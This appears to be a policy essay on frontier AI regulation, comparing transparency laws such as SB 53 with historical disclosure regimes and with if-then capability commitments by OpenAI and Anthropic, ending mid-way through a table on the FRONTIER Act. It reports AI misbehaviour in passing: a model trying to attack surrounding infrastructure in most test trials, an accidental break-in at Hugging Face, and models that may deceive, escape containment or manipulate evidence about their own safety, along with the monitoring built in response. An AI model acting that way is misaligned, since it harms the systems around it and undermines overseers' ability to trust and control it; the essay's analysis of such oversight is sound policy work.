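The participants who wanted transparency also wanted stronger requirements than those in current American law. Their most common proposals included mandatory reports on progress in automating AI research and more visibility into how companies use models internally. IFP, by contrast, recommends against legally requiring companies to publish automation figures. One reason for such a requirement is that companies may increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use, as 17 participants expected.

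The study is more useful for its arguments than for its percentages. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random and recruited ten of them through recommendations and professional contacts. One person developed the categories for the analysis, and Anthropic's Claude sorted some of the answers. The interviews took place before Mythos and the OpenAI break-in, events that might have changed some participants' minds about red lines.

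### What legislators would pass

Winter and Bullock's last argument is for readers who still want stricter rules. Writing in April 2026, they argue that transparency laws can pass, whereas an international ban on frontier development or a moratorium on data centres has no realistic chance in the near future. Someone who wants either measure can therefore support transparency laws and keep campaigning for it.

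Their best evidence is SB 1047, which technology companies fought and Newsom vetoed. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reported that analysts gave SB 53 a better chance because it replaced engineering requirements with standardised disclosure. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* says comprehensive state AI laws had struggled against business opposition and discouragement from the federal government.

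Even the modest bill had to be scaled back. Besides the lower fines and narrower incident definitions, late amendments excused false statements that a company had made reasonably and in good faith, according to the California Assembly. They also barred local governments from regulating frontier models.

However, the SB 1047 episode is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the bill passed the legislature and one governor stopped it. When Amodei writes that transparency had "felt like all that was possible", he is also partly describing limits that his own industry had lobbied for. OpenAI opposed SB 53, and Amodei wrote two public letters about SB 1047, a bill he describes having mixed feelings about.

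Those limits changed quickly. Within five months of Winter and Bullock's essay, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety requirements based on capability. Neither of the measures they called unrealistic has become law, so their narrow prediction has held up. But compulsory testing, which is stricter than a transparency law and weaker than a worldwide ban, had seemed politically hopeless and then won the support of leading companies. Political feasibility is therefore a good reason to pass the weaker bill now, but not a good reason to put off drafting the stronger one.

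### When a foundation is enough to build on

A government that starts with transparency and expertise has to finish that work before it needs the results. If timelines are short, the United States is badly placed to do so. Bullock notes that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock consider even the British budget far too small. Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028, and California's register of auditors may not open until 2029.

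The work also has to give officials warnings that arrive before the harm and are specific enough to justify a response. In 2026, most of the important warnings came from companies' voluntary disclosures and METR's invited look at Anthropic rather than from transparency laws, so the government couldn't count on receiving the next one.

Someone also needs the power to act on what transparency reveals. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse them. Their example is the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They admit that a government might need to do the same things quickly in a real emergency. The transparency laws played no part in the export-control order against Fable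 5, which Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates to 12 June, within days of Amodei's essay.

The plan succeeds only if the work is finished in time, a usable warning comes and someone can act on it, so its chance of success is the product of those three chances. If the median forecast for transformative AI is two years away, a three-year programme has a 35% chance of finishing first. If there is then an 80% chance of a usable warning, and an 80% chance that someone can act on it, the plan has about a 23% chance of success. With a ten-year median, that rises to about 52%. The 80% figures are guesses, and generous ones for a country that has to improvise with export controls.

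Faster hiring and a larger budget would mainly improve the first two chances. To improve the third, a legislature has to grant authority before the warning comes. It could limit the risk of abuse by defining which danger would activate that authority and what officials could then do. Winter and Bullock include conditional rules of this kind among their flexible measures.

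## Did disclosure rules lead to binding regulation in the past, and how quickly?

Advocates of starting with transparency assume that stronger rules will follow once officials know enough to write them. In five of the six well-known cases below, a binding rule followed 4 to 44 years later. In the sixth, American securities law, disclosure is still the main tool after more than 90 years.

A binding rule here is one that limits what a company may do or lets officials stop it, rather than only requiring it to provide information. The coal entry begins with the government's duty to investigate and advise, because mine owners at first had almost no obligations to the federal government.

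| Case | First step | Binding rule | Years between | What prompted the binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US coal mines | 1910: a federal bureau studies accidents and gives advice | 1952: inspectors can order miners out of danger; 1969: fines for every violation | 42 and 59 | Explosions in 1951 and 1968, and black lung disease |
| US medicines | 1906: truthful labels | 1938: proof of safety before sale; 1962: proof of effectiveness | 32 and 56 | Deaths from an untested medicine in 1937; thalidomide |
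| US cigarettes | 1965: a health warning on packets | 2009: federal regulation of the product | 44 | Decades of lawsuits, then a new president and Congress |
| US toxic emissions | 1986: factories report what they release | 1990: control standards for 189 air pollutants | 4 | The first published figures, and a wider rewrite of clean-air law |
| EU companies' social and environmental impact | 2014: large companies report on it | 2024: the largest must find and reduce harm in their supply chains | 10 | A factory collapse in Bangladesh in 2013, campaigns and national laws |
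| US securities | 1933: companies disclose their finances to investors | None that replaces disclosure | More than 90 so far | None |

### Disasters decided the dates

Explosions killed more than 600 American coal miners in December 1907, 362 of them at Monongah, West Virginia. Two years later a mine fire at Cherry, Illinois, killed 259 people. Congress responded in 1910 by creating the Bureau of Mines (Breslin, 2010, *One Hundred Years of Federal Mining Safety and Health Research*). The Bureau could study accidents, train miners and publish advice, but its staff needed the owner's permission to enter a mine. In 1932 they wrote 204 confidential safety reports on mines and other sites, gave 84 of them to the operators and published none.

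A 1941 law gave federal inspectors the right to enter coal mines but no power to enforce anything. Forbes (1951), in *Federal Coal-Mine Inspection*, calls the law the direct result of public interest in mine safety after a series of disasters in 1940. Over the next four and a half years, mining companies followed about 200,000 of the inspectors' recommendations, or 35%. In 1947 Congress added safety standards without any penalties, and these expired after a year, according to the Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*.

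On 21 December 1951, an explosion killed 119 miners at West Frankfort, Illinois. About seven months later, Congress allowed inspectors to order miners out of a mine in imminent danger. But the law set no fines for breaking the safety standards themselves, and it exempted mines with fewer than 15 employees. The 1969 Act introduced fines for every violation after an explosion killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia. Americans watched that disaster on television, and West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *President Nixon Signs Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act* describes how widows protested in Washington and 40,000 miners went on strike.

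Congress relied on the Bureau's research to decide what to require. By 1922 the Bureau's tests had confirmed that rock dusting, which means spreading powdered rock in a mine, helps prevent coal dust from exploding. In 1950 about 70% of underground bituminous mines still didn't do this, although the mines that did were larger and produced most of the coal. Investigators thought poor rock dusting had contributed to the West Frankfort explosion, and the 1952 Act made the practice compulsory. Within a year more than 1,500 mines had used rock dust for the first time.

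With black lung, the disease miners get from breathing coal dust, the government again knew what to do decades before it made anyone do it. By 1949 American researchers could see that the disease was a major problem, but Congress set no dust limit until 1969.

Medicines followed a similar course. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts nearly 100 food and drug bills in Congress between 1879 and 1906, when one based mainly on truthful labelling passed. Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, explains that under this law manufacturers did not have to send the government anything before selling a drug. Officials had to prove that a label was false and, from 1912, that a seller who falsely promised a cure meant to defraud people. In one case, they showed a jury death certificates of diabetics who had used Banbar, a horsetail extract sold for diabetes, but the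 jury sided with the seller.

By 1933 the FDA had plenty of evidence that the 1906 law was failing. It put together an exhibition of products that were useless or dangerous but legal, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a drink containing radium. A reporter named it the "American Chamber of Horrors". Even so, a bill to replace the law stalled in Congress for five years, according to *Part II* of the agency's own history.

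Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that the two sides had resolved most of their arguments by 1937, but Congress had stalled. That autumn a new medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 107 people, many of them children. Its maker had dissolved the drug in a chemical related to antifreeze without testing whether the mixture was poisonous. The following June, Congress passed a stronger version of the bill that required manufacturers to show a drug was safe before selling it.

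The 1962 reform required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. Congress passed it after thalidomide, a sleeping pill, had caused malformations in thousands of babies in Western Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept the pill off the American market, and Senator Estes Kefauver had already held hearings on the poor evidence behind many drugs. This precedent is more hopeful than the others because legislators acted on a disaster abroad and a near miss at home. But Kelsey could hold the drug back only because the 1938 law required companies to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug.

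Congress passed binding laws fairly quickly once people had died: about seven months after West Frankfort, eight after the elixir deaths and thirteen after Farmington. Most of the decades in the table were therefore spent waiting for a disaster bad enough to break the deadlock, rather than learning or drafting.

### How the cigarette warning got in the way

Cigarettes are the worst case for the idea that a mild law leads to a strong one. In 1964 the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer. A law passed the next year required packets, from 1966, to carry a single line saying that smoking may be hazardous to health. Bommasani and colleagues report that tobacco companies lobbied for this line over stronger warnings. A proposal in South Dakota would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. The federal law then overrode tougher efforts by the states.

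It also helped defeat an attempt at regulation 35 years later. In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes, on the ground that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, for two main reasons according to FindLaw's summary of the decision. First, anything the FDA regulates has to be safe and effective for its intended use, so the agency would have had to ban cigarettes, which Congress clearly had not wanted. Second, Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, and the Court took these as evidence that Congress had already decided how to deal with tobacco.

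Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* adds that the FDA had often denied having this authority. Congress granted it in 2009, and by then the largest American cigarette company supported the bill.

A court could read an AI transparency law in the same way. If an agency tried to restrict a dangerous model under an older power, such as export controls, the developer could argue that Congress had considered frontier AI and chosen to require reports instead. Legislators could reduce this risk by adding a clause that preserves existing powers.

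The most damaging information about tobacco came out through lawsuits, and the warning label did little to help those lawsuits. Internal documents showed that companies had confirmed the harm in their own research while publicly casting doubt on it. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general and agreed to payments estimated at $200–240 billion over the first 25 years.

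Bommasani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which oil companies publicly stressed uncertainty about global warming while their own scientists modelled it quite accurately. A disclosure rule might have exposed the contradiction much earlier. It might not have changed policy much, though, because independent academics were publishing similar projections at the time. The main thing the public didn't know was that the companies agreed with those projections.

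### Published figures and toxic emissions

The strongest precedent for starting with transparency is the Toxics Release Inventory. In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. In August 1985 a smaller leak from a plant in West Virginia sent more than a hundred people to hospital. In 1986 Congress required American factories to report their annual releases of some 300 chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to publish the results.

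The first national figures, published in 1989, showed that factories were putting more than two billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, far more than most people had expected. In November 1990 Congress told the EPA to set control standards for 189 air pollutants. A disaster had led to the disclosure rule, but the case for the binding rule, which came only four years later, rested largely on the disclosed figures.

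AI legislators would find this hard to repeat. The EPA had been able to limit hazardous air pollutants since 1970 but had done so for only seven, so Congress was repairing an existing system rather than building a new one. Congress was also rewriting the whole Clean Air Act to address acid rain and smog, so the rules on toxic chemicals could pass as part of that larger bill. Even after the statute passed in 1990, the EPA had up to ten years to write the standards, and factories generally had about three years after that to comply.

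Disclosure may also have reduced pollution directly. Reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, and supporters of the Inventory often credit publicity, but how much pollution actually fell is disputed. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the companies' figures with readings from EPA air monitors. Large reported reductions did not always show up in the air readings, and they concluded that companies had probably reported lead and nitric acid releases inaccurately.

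Reporting thresholds can also make emissions appear to fall more than they did. In Massachusetts, a plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a certain amount, so a plant whose use drops just below the threshold disappears from the data, as if its emissions had fallen to zero. Lori Bennear estimated that this effect could explain up to 40% of the state's apparent decline in emissions. Other regulation, including the 1990 standards, would account for some of the rest.

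Figures on AI incidents could mislead in the same way. If developers report fewer critical safety incidents in 2028 than in 2027, their models may have become safer, or the developers may have become better at keeping events just outside the legal definition.

Coal mining offers better evidence that information can save lives without enforcement. In *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980) compared the trend in miners' deaths before and after the laws of 1941, 1952 and 1969, and found that the 1941 and 1969 laws significantly reduced the fatality rate. The 1941 result is surprising because inspectors could then only recommend changes. A comparison over time can't fully separate the law's effect from other changes in the mines during the Second World War, but it suggests that following a third of the recommendations considerably reduced deaths.

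The inspectors of 1941 went underground to look at the mines themselves instead of relying on what the owners chose to write down. The closest equivalent in AI is an outside evaluator working inside the company, like METR at Anthropic, rather than a published safety framework. The coal evidence therefore supports legal access for inspectors more than it supports the kind of disclosure SB 53 requires.

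### Europe's retreat and Wall Street's disclosure rules

In 2014 the EU adopted its first broad rules on sustainability reporting, which required large companies to report on their effects on the environment, workers and human rights. Ten years later it adopted a due-diligence law that would require the largest companies to look for serious harm in their own operations and supply chains and address it.

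It is hard to tell how much the reports contributed. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, many of whom made clothes for Western brands. The disaster gave campaigners a powerful example. France passed its own due-diligence law in 2017 and Germany followed in 2021, which gave some companies a reason to prefer a single European rule.

The law was then narrowed before it applied to any company. As adopted in 2024, it would eventually have covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to raise these limits to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. They also dropped the duty to adopt a climate transition plan and delayed compliance until July 2029. By then 15 years will have passed since the reporting law, so counting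 only the years between two statutes underestimates how long it takes to bind a company.

American securities law hardly moved towards binding limits. Before the crash of 1929, officials in many states could stop a company from selling shares they considered unfair or unsound. The federal law Congress passed in 1933 instead lets a company offer the public a very risky investment as long as it describes the risks truthfully. In 1996 Congress stopped states from applying their own merit tests to shares listed on the main national exchanges, so the disclosure law gradually displaced the stricter state laws.

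Financial disclosure rules have become much more demanding. In *Full Disclosure*, a 2007 book on transparency policy, Fung, Graham and Weil attribute the improvements to crises. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, for example, Congress made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and created a board to oversee auditors. A transparency law can therefore improve a great deal without giving regulators the power to block anything.

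### When disclosure changes what companies do

Securities disclosure has lasted partly because investors want the information, know how to use it and can sell their shares if they dislike what they read. The audiences for most other disclosure rules are less motivated or less able to act on the information. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analysed eighteen American and international disclosure policies and found that such policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive. The information was often incomplete, impossible to understand or irrelevant to the people it was supposed to help.

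They describe a chain in which each link can fail. People have to notice the information and let it affect what they buy, where they work or where they live. The company then has to notice that its customers or workers have changed their behaviour, and has to respond by reducing the harm rather than by finding a loophole. A review of the book, The American Prospect's *Sunlight Solution*, lists the conditions under which this is likely to work:

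- the lack of information contributes substantially to the risk, and disclosure can fill the gap
- people can agree on how to measure performance
- users have the will, the ability and the understanding to make better choices

Frontier AI meets the first condition, since developers know far more about their models than anyone else. It does badly on the second because nobody has an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. The third is the hardest to meet because, while a smoker can quit and a driver can buy a safer car, Bommasani and colleagues point out that individuals can't meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society. If a company's model might help someone start a pandemic, a customer who switches to a competitor is in as much danger as before.

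Consumer pressure can therefore do little about the largest risks from AI. The important readers of disclosures are insurers, investors, the companies' own staff, and officials, who may have no power to act.

Politics also tends to weaken disclosure rules over time. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2003) notes that companies may see disclosure as a threat to their reputation or markets, while its benefits are often spread thinly across people who rarely organise to defend it. In an earlier brief, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2002) examine why some transparency systems improve while others stagnate or turn into costly paperwork. Coal miners had a union that could strike, and investors have banks and analysts who depend on company accounts. AI safety groups campaign for better reporting, but few of their supporters would notice if California quietly stopped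 enforcing its reporting rules.

### Aviation began with licences

In American aviation, binding regulation came first. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced federal licences for pilots and safety certificates for aircraft, 23 years after the first powered flight. Industry leaders had asked for federal rules because they thought flying could not become a large business until the public trusted it. A national system for confidential incident reporting came only in 1976.

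That system also followed a disaster. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and barely cleared the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System and had NASA run it, so that pilots could admit mistakes to an agency with no power to punish them.

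Pilots had good reason to file reports, since the FAA could already correct a misleading chart, change a procedure or ground an aircraft. Binding regulation also came first for medicines. From 1938, manufacturers had to show the FDA that new drugs were safe, but Meadows notes that Congress did not require reports of adverse events until 1962.

So in two of the industries that people most often cite as models for AI, the regulator had power over the product decades before it had a good reporting system. This shows that an industry doesn't have to start with reporting. It doesn't prove that power should always come first, since the TWA crash is a fair example of what happens when a powerful regulator lacks information.

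The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, on President Biden's orders, to study major cyberattacks and publish what it learned. The Board was modeled on aviation accident investigations but lacked the powers of aviation investigators. It could not compel companies to give evidence or to follow its advice.

The Board still did useful work. In April 2024 it concluded that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service the year before had been preventable, and it criticised the company's security culture unusually plainly. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the Board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The Board had lasted just under three years. Congress had never written it into law, so the department could close it with a memo. An AI incident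 office that depended on an executive order would be just as easy to close.

### The cases people forget

These examples probably make escalation look more common than it is. People remember the 1906 drug law because it led to broader regulation. Official agency histories rarely cover reporting rules that lapsed without leading to anything further, and nobody has a complete list of reporting rules from which to calculate a success rate. Five of the six cases here led to binding rules, but that does not mean AI transparency laws have an 83% chance of doing the same.

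Many disclosure rules were never meant as a first step toward binding regulation. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, observe that governments increasingly turn to disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. Their example is the American requirement to print calorie counts on menus, which Congress passed in 2010. No limit on the calories in a restaurant meal has followed, and hardly anyone expected one. A transparency law is a good deal more likely to lead to binding regulation if its supporters still want it after the law passes, and many of SB 53's supporters plainly do.

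Disasters don't always lead to binding rules either. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself, which was supposed to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of his control and compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. Researchers had been warning about weak computer security for years. A court convicted Morris, but, as Bommasani and colleagues recount, policymakers dealt with the individual incident and left the underlying weaknesses in place, which became much harder to fix once the internet had grown. The worm is an uncomfortably close precedent for the Hugging Face break-in, because both alarmed experts, injured nobody and exposed a problem that the whole industry shared.

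The selection can also mislead in the other direction, since some disclosure rules may have stayed as they were because they worked or because the harm turned out to be small. And the cases can't show whether disclosure speeds up binding rules, because that would require a comparison with similar industries that never had a disclosure law. Bommasani and colleagues give one example of regulation without a long disclosure stage. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in all new cars from 1968. That nine-year gap is shorter than most of the intervals in the table, although a seat belt is far simpler to regulate than an AI model.

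### Decades of delay on a timeline of a few years

In five cases, the first binding rule came 4, 10, 32, 42 and 44 years after the disclosure rules, a median of 32 years. Counting securities law as a sixth case, still without a binding rule, raises the median to 37. Six hand-picked cases can't give a precise figure, but the typical wait was clearly closer to a generation than to a single term of office.

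With a constant yearly chance that transformative AI arrives, the chance that a binding rule comes first is as follows.

| Years from disclosure to binding rule | Median arrival in two years | Median arrival in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4, as with toxic emissions | 25% | 76% |
| 10, as with EU due diligence | 3% | 50% |
| 32, as with medicines | Less than 0.01% | 11% |

Even the fastest precedent would probably be too slow on the shorter timeline, and the table understates how long regulation took because it counts only the time until the law passed.

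AI rules may well move faster than the rules in the six historical cases. California added audit laws within a year of passing SB 53, which is faster than any of those cases. Most of the delay in the historical cases was also spent waiting for a disaster, and AI incidents have been occurring every few months. If one killed about as many people as the elixir or the West Frankfort explosion, Congress could plausibly pass a binding rule within a year, especially since it already has a draft. In 1938, it helped a great deal that legislators had already debated the bill for five years when the need became urgent.

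Enforcement could also start quickly if the agency was ready. After the 1969 Act, the Bureau of Mines grew from 327 inspectors in March 1970 to 1,000 by mid-1971, but it had already been studying coal mines for sixty years. This is a good argument for building up CAISI early, whether or not one supports transparency laws.

A government that expects to follow the historical pattern is relying on a disaster that is large enough to frighten legislators, small enough to recover from, and early enough to leave a year or more for the response. None of the six original laws specified a finding that would require the government to adopt stronger rules. Supporters of such rules had to win a new vote each time, and in coal mining and medicines they usually won only after people had died.

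## Can commitments triggered by dangerous capabilities bridge the gap?

An if-then commitment is a company's promise, or a government's rule, that a defined restriction will apply once someone finds a defined capability or risk. Unlike the old disclosure laws, it specifies in advance what finding will trigger a stronger rule. AI companies have made if-then commitments since 2023, and in July 2026 members of Congress proposed a legal version in the FRONTIER Act.

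### How a trigger works

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it for the Carnegie Endowment in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is an AI that could coach an amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. The commitment has four parts:

1. A capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire. Here, the AI's advice would give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist training, a substantial chance (say, above 10%) of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.
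2. A test of whether a model is at or near the threshold.
3. Required safeguards. Even a determined user must reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to get hold of the model's weights.
4. A halt. A developer that can't provide the safeguards must not release or even store such a model, which probably means pausing development as the threshold approaches.

Weapons advice is only one possible trigger. In December 2024 Karnofsky proposed six candidates in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024).

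The test is the hardest part to get right. Ideally, developers would give amateurs a laboratory and the AI and see whether they could make and release a weapon, but nobody can do that safely. Volunteers could work with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but that is slow and expensive. Developers therefore mostly use simple tests that are easier than making a weapon, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good adviser, which helps rule the danger out, but a model that does well may still be useless in a laboratory. Karnofsky suggests starting the restriction when the capability seems near, to leave a buffer.

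If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about timelines. Someone who expects a dangerous capability next year can expect serious safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never arrive can expect to pay for little more than some testing. Such a commitment can therefore be low-regret even when the restriction is severe, because the restriction takes effect only if the capability arrives or a test falsely detects it.

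Karnofsky thought regulators might be able to build on the commitments in about two years, roughly when the FRONTIER Act appeared. But he warned against assuming that the commitments would be ready to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if those arrived within a few years. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in the industry, though he concludes that developers need stricter rules than they would choose for themselves.

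### OpenAI pauses some of its training

OpenAI published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. As Karnofsky described it, the framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI would not release a model still rated above medium after safeguards, or further develop one rated critical.

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version defined the capabilities that would trigger safeguards, but a critique from that month, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet specified what safeguards a critical capability would require.

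OpenAI needed it sixteen months later, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model's hacking ability is critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

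OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave further details on 18 August. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused development work over safety.

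The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the critical threshold and said that the company's safeguards were now good enough for release.

The company estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56% of trials with its usual safeguards off.

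It is less clear that the threshold caused the pause. *Path to Astra* describes the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part. The August post cites both the threshold and the break-in, and OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in. OpenAI had just attacked another company's systems by accident, so it might well have paused without any framework.

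OpenAI also made every decision itself. It chose the tests, wrote many of the safeguards after the alarm and judged them sufficient 25 days later, in the same post that formally declared the model critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the company informed the administration voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting the framework because its models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI had good reasons to update the framework, but a company also has the most to gain from looser wording when its next product is close to a threshold.

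### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic similarly promised to stop training a model that crossed a threshold unless it had adequate safeguards. It dropped this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, explains why. If a careful company stops while its rivals continue, the companies with the weakest safeguards set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it won't promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

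The policy still includes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay its own work if necessary.
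- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The list omits a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic promises only to consider a pause in this case, which is probably the most dangerous and perhaps the most likely. It may also justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models impose similar risks anyway. If that argument is a major part of its justification, Anthropic must publish its reasoning and get approval from its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

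*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes an initially rather negative reaction to the rewrite but notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. A commenter on the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The commenter is right about the size of the change. In 2024 Karnofsky had also read the policy as a commitment to pause when needed, and he suggested that companies write explicit escape clauses in case a less careful rival got close. Anthropic could have included such a clause from the start, and outsiders would then have known how far they could rely on its promise.

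Other companies had also kept discretion over how to respond. Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's 2025 revision, the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed possible safeguards without tying them to particular thresholds. If a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready, the company could pause or "implement additional protocols".

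Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company can stop some work for two weeks and remain competitive, so that claim is too strong. But nobody has tested whether a leading company would stop for six months while a rival caught up.

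California's SB 53 lets the attorney general, who may be unable to enforce a promise to pause that appears only in a voluntary policy, sue a company that breaks its published safety framework. Both companies keep their voluntary policies apart from the documents they write for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that applies only the "relevant parts" of its approach, and Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks.

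### Automated research is hard to measure

For anyone with short timelines, the most important threshold is the point at which AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has also found this threshold the hardest to define.

Anthropic added an AI research threshold to its policy in October 2024. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it wanted. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The new version referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, which some readers thought might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. In July it added that AI would not meet the threshold if it merely kept progress from slowing.

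Each clarification is defensible, but both delay the trigger. Cotra calculates that doubling the pace of software progress through labour alone takes about four times as much labour, so a company could double its researchers' productivity well before it doubled its pace of progress.

Under the July definition, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also crosses the threshold if the company observes or expects twice the earlier rate of progress, with automation as a plausible main cause and further acceleration likely. In autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which matches the rate in the second condition. The estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, so even after eleven weeks of access to internal data, outsiders could not say for certain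 whether the company had reached that rate.

Crossing the line would have limited consequences. Anthropic would have to get an outside review of its risk report if it heavily redacted the public version. It also plans to strengthen security and monitor its own AI development more closely. It would have to delay development only in the two situations that depend on competitors.

OpenAI has a similar threshold for self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that this threshold requires a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's requires a doubling, and that OpenAI never defines the "generational improvement" it would use to measure the speed-up. Self-improvement was also the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 safety report with no outside evaluators. The critique proposes that companies halt when an independent body finds that AI can succeed half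 the time at software tasks that take a human two months. That threshold would be much clearer, but someone would first have to create enough two-month tasks and measure how long people take to complete them.

The faster AI improves, the lower the capability threshold that triggers a commitment must be. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and needs six more to build safeguards, so it wants a year's warning. IFP cites data showing that the length of software tasks AI can handle doubles about every seven months. At that rate, task length grows 3.3-fold in a year, so the threshold must be set at 30% of the dangerous level. If progress is twice as fast, task length grows almost elevenfold in a year, and the threshold must be set at 9%. A model at that level may look harmless, and few companies would want to stop work because of it.

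Very capable models could also mislead their testers. Anthropic's policy warns that by the time AI has automated research, AI systems may be producing much of the evidence about their own safety and may be able to manipulate it.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies have already passed triggers that a sensible person would have chosen in 2020, such as deceptive behaviour or an escape from containment in a toy example, and that they should act as if they had made those commitments then. This is a fair warning that dangers look smaller as people get used to them, but some early triggers were poorly chosen. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic reason for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had chosen was dangerous enough to require them. Outsiders can't easily tell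 such a correction from an excuse, so someone other than the company should have to approve it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to stop a model. The bill text on Representative Lori Trahan's website divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of any tier below.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties added |
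|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | A published safety framework, an annual audit and registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

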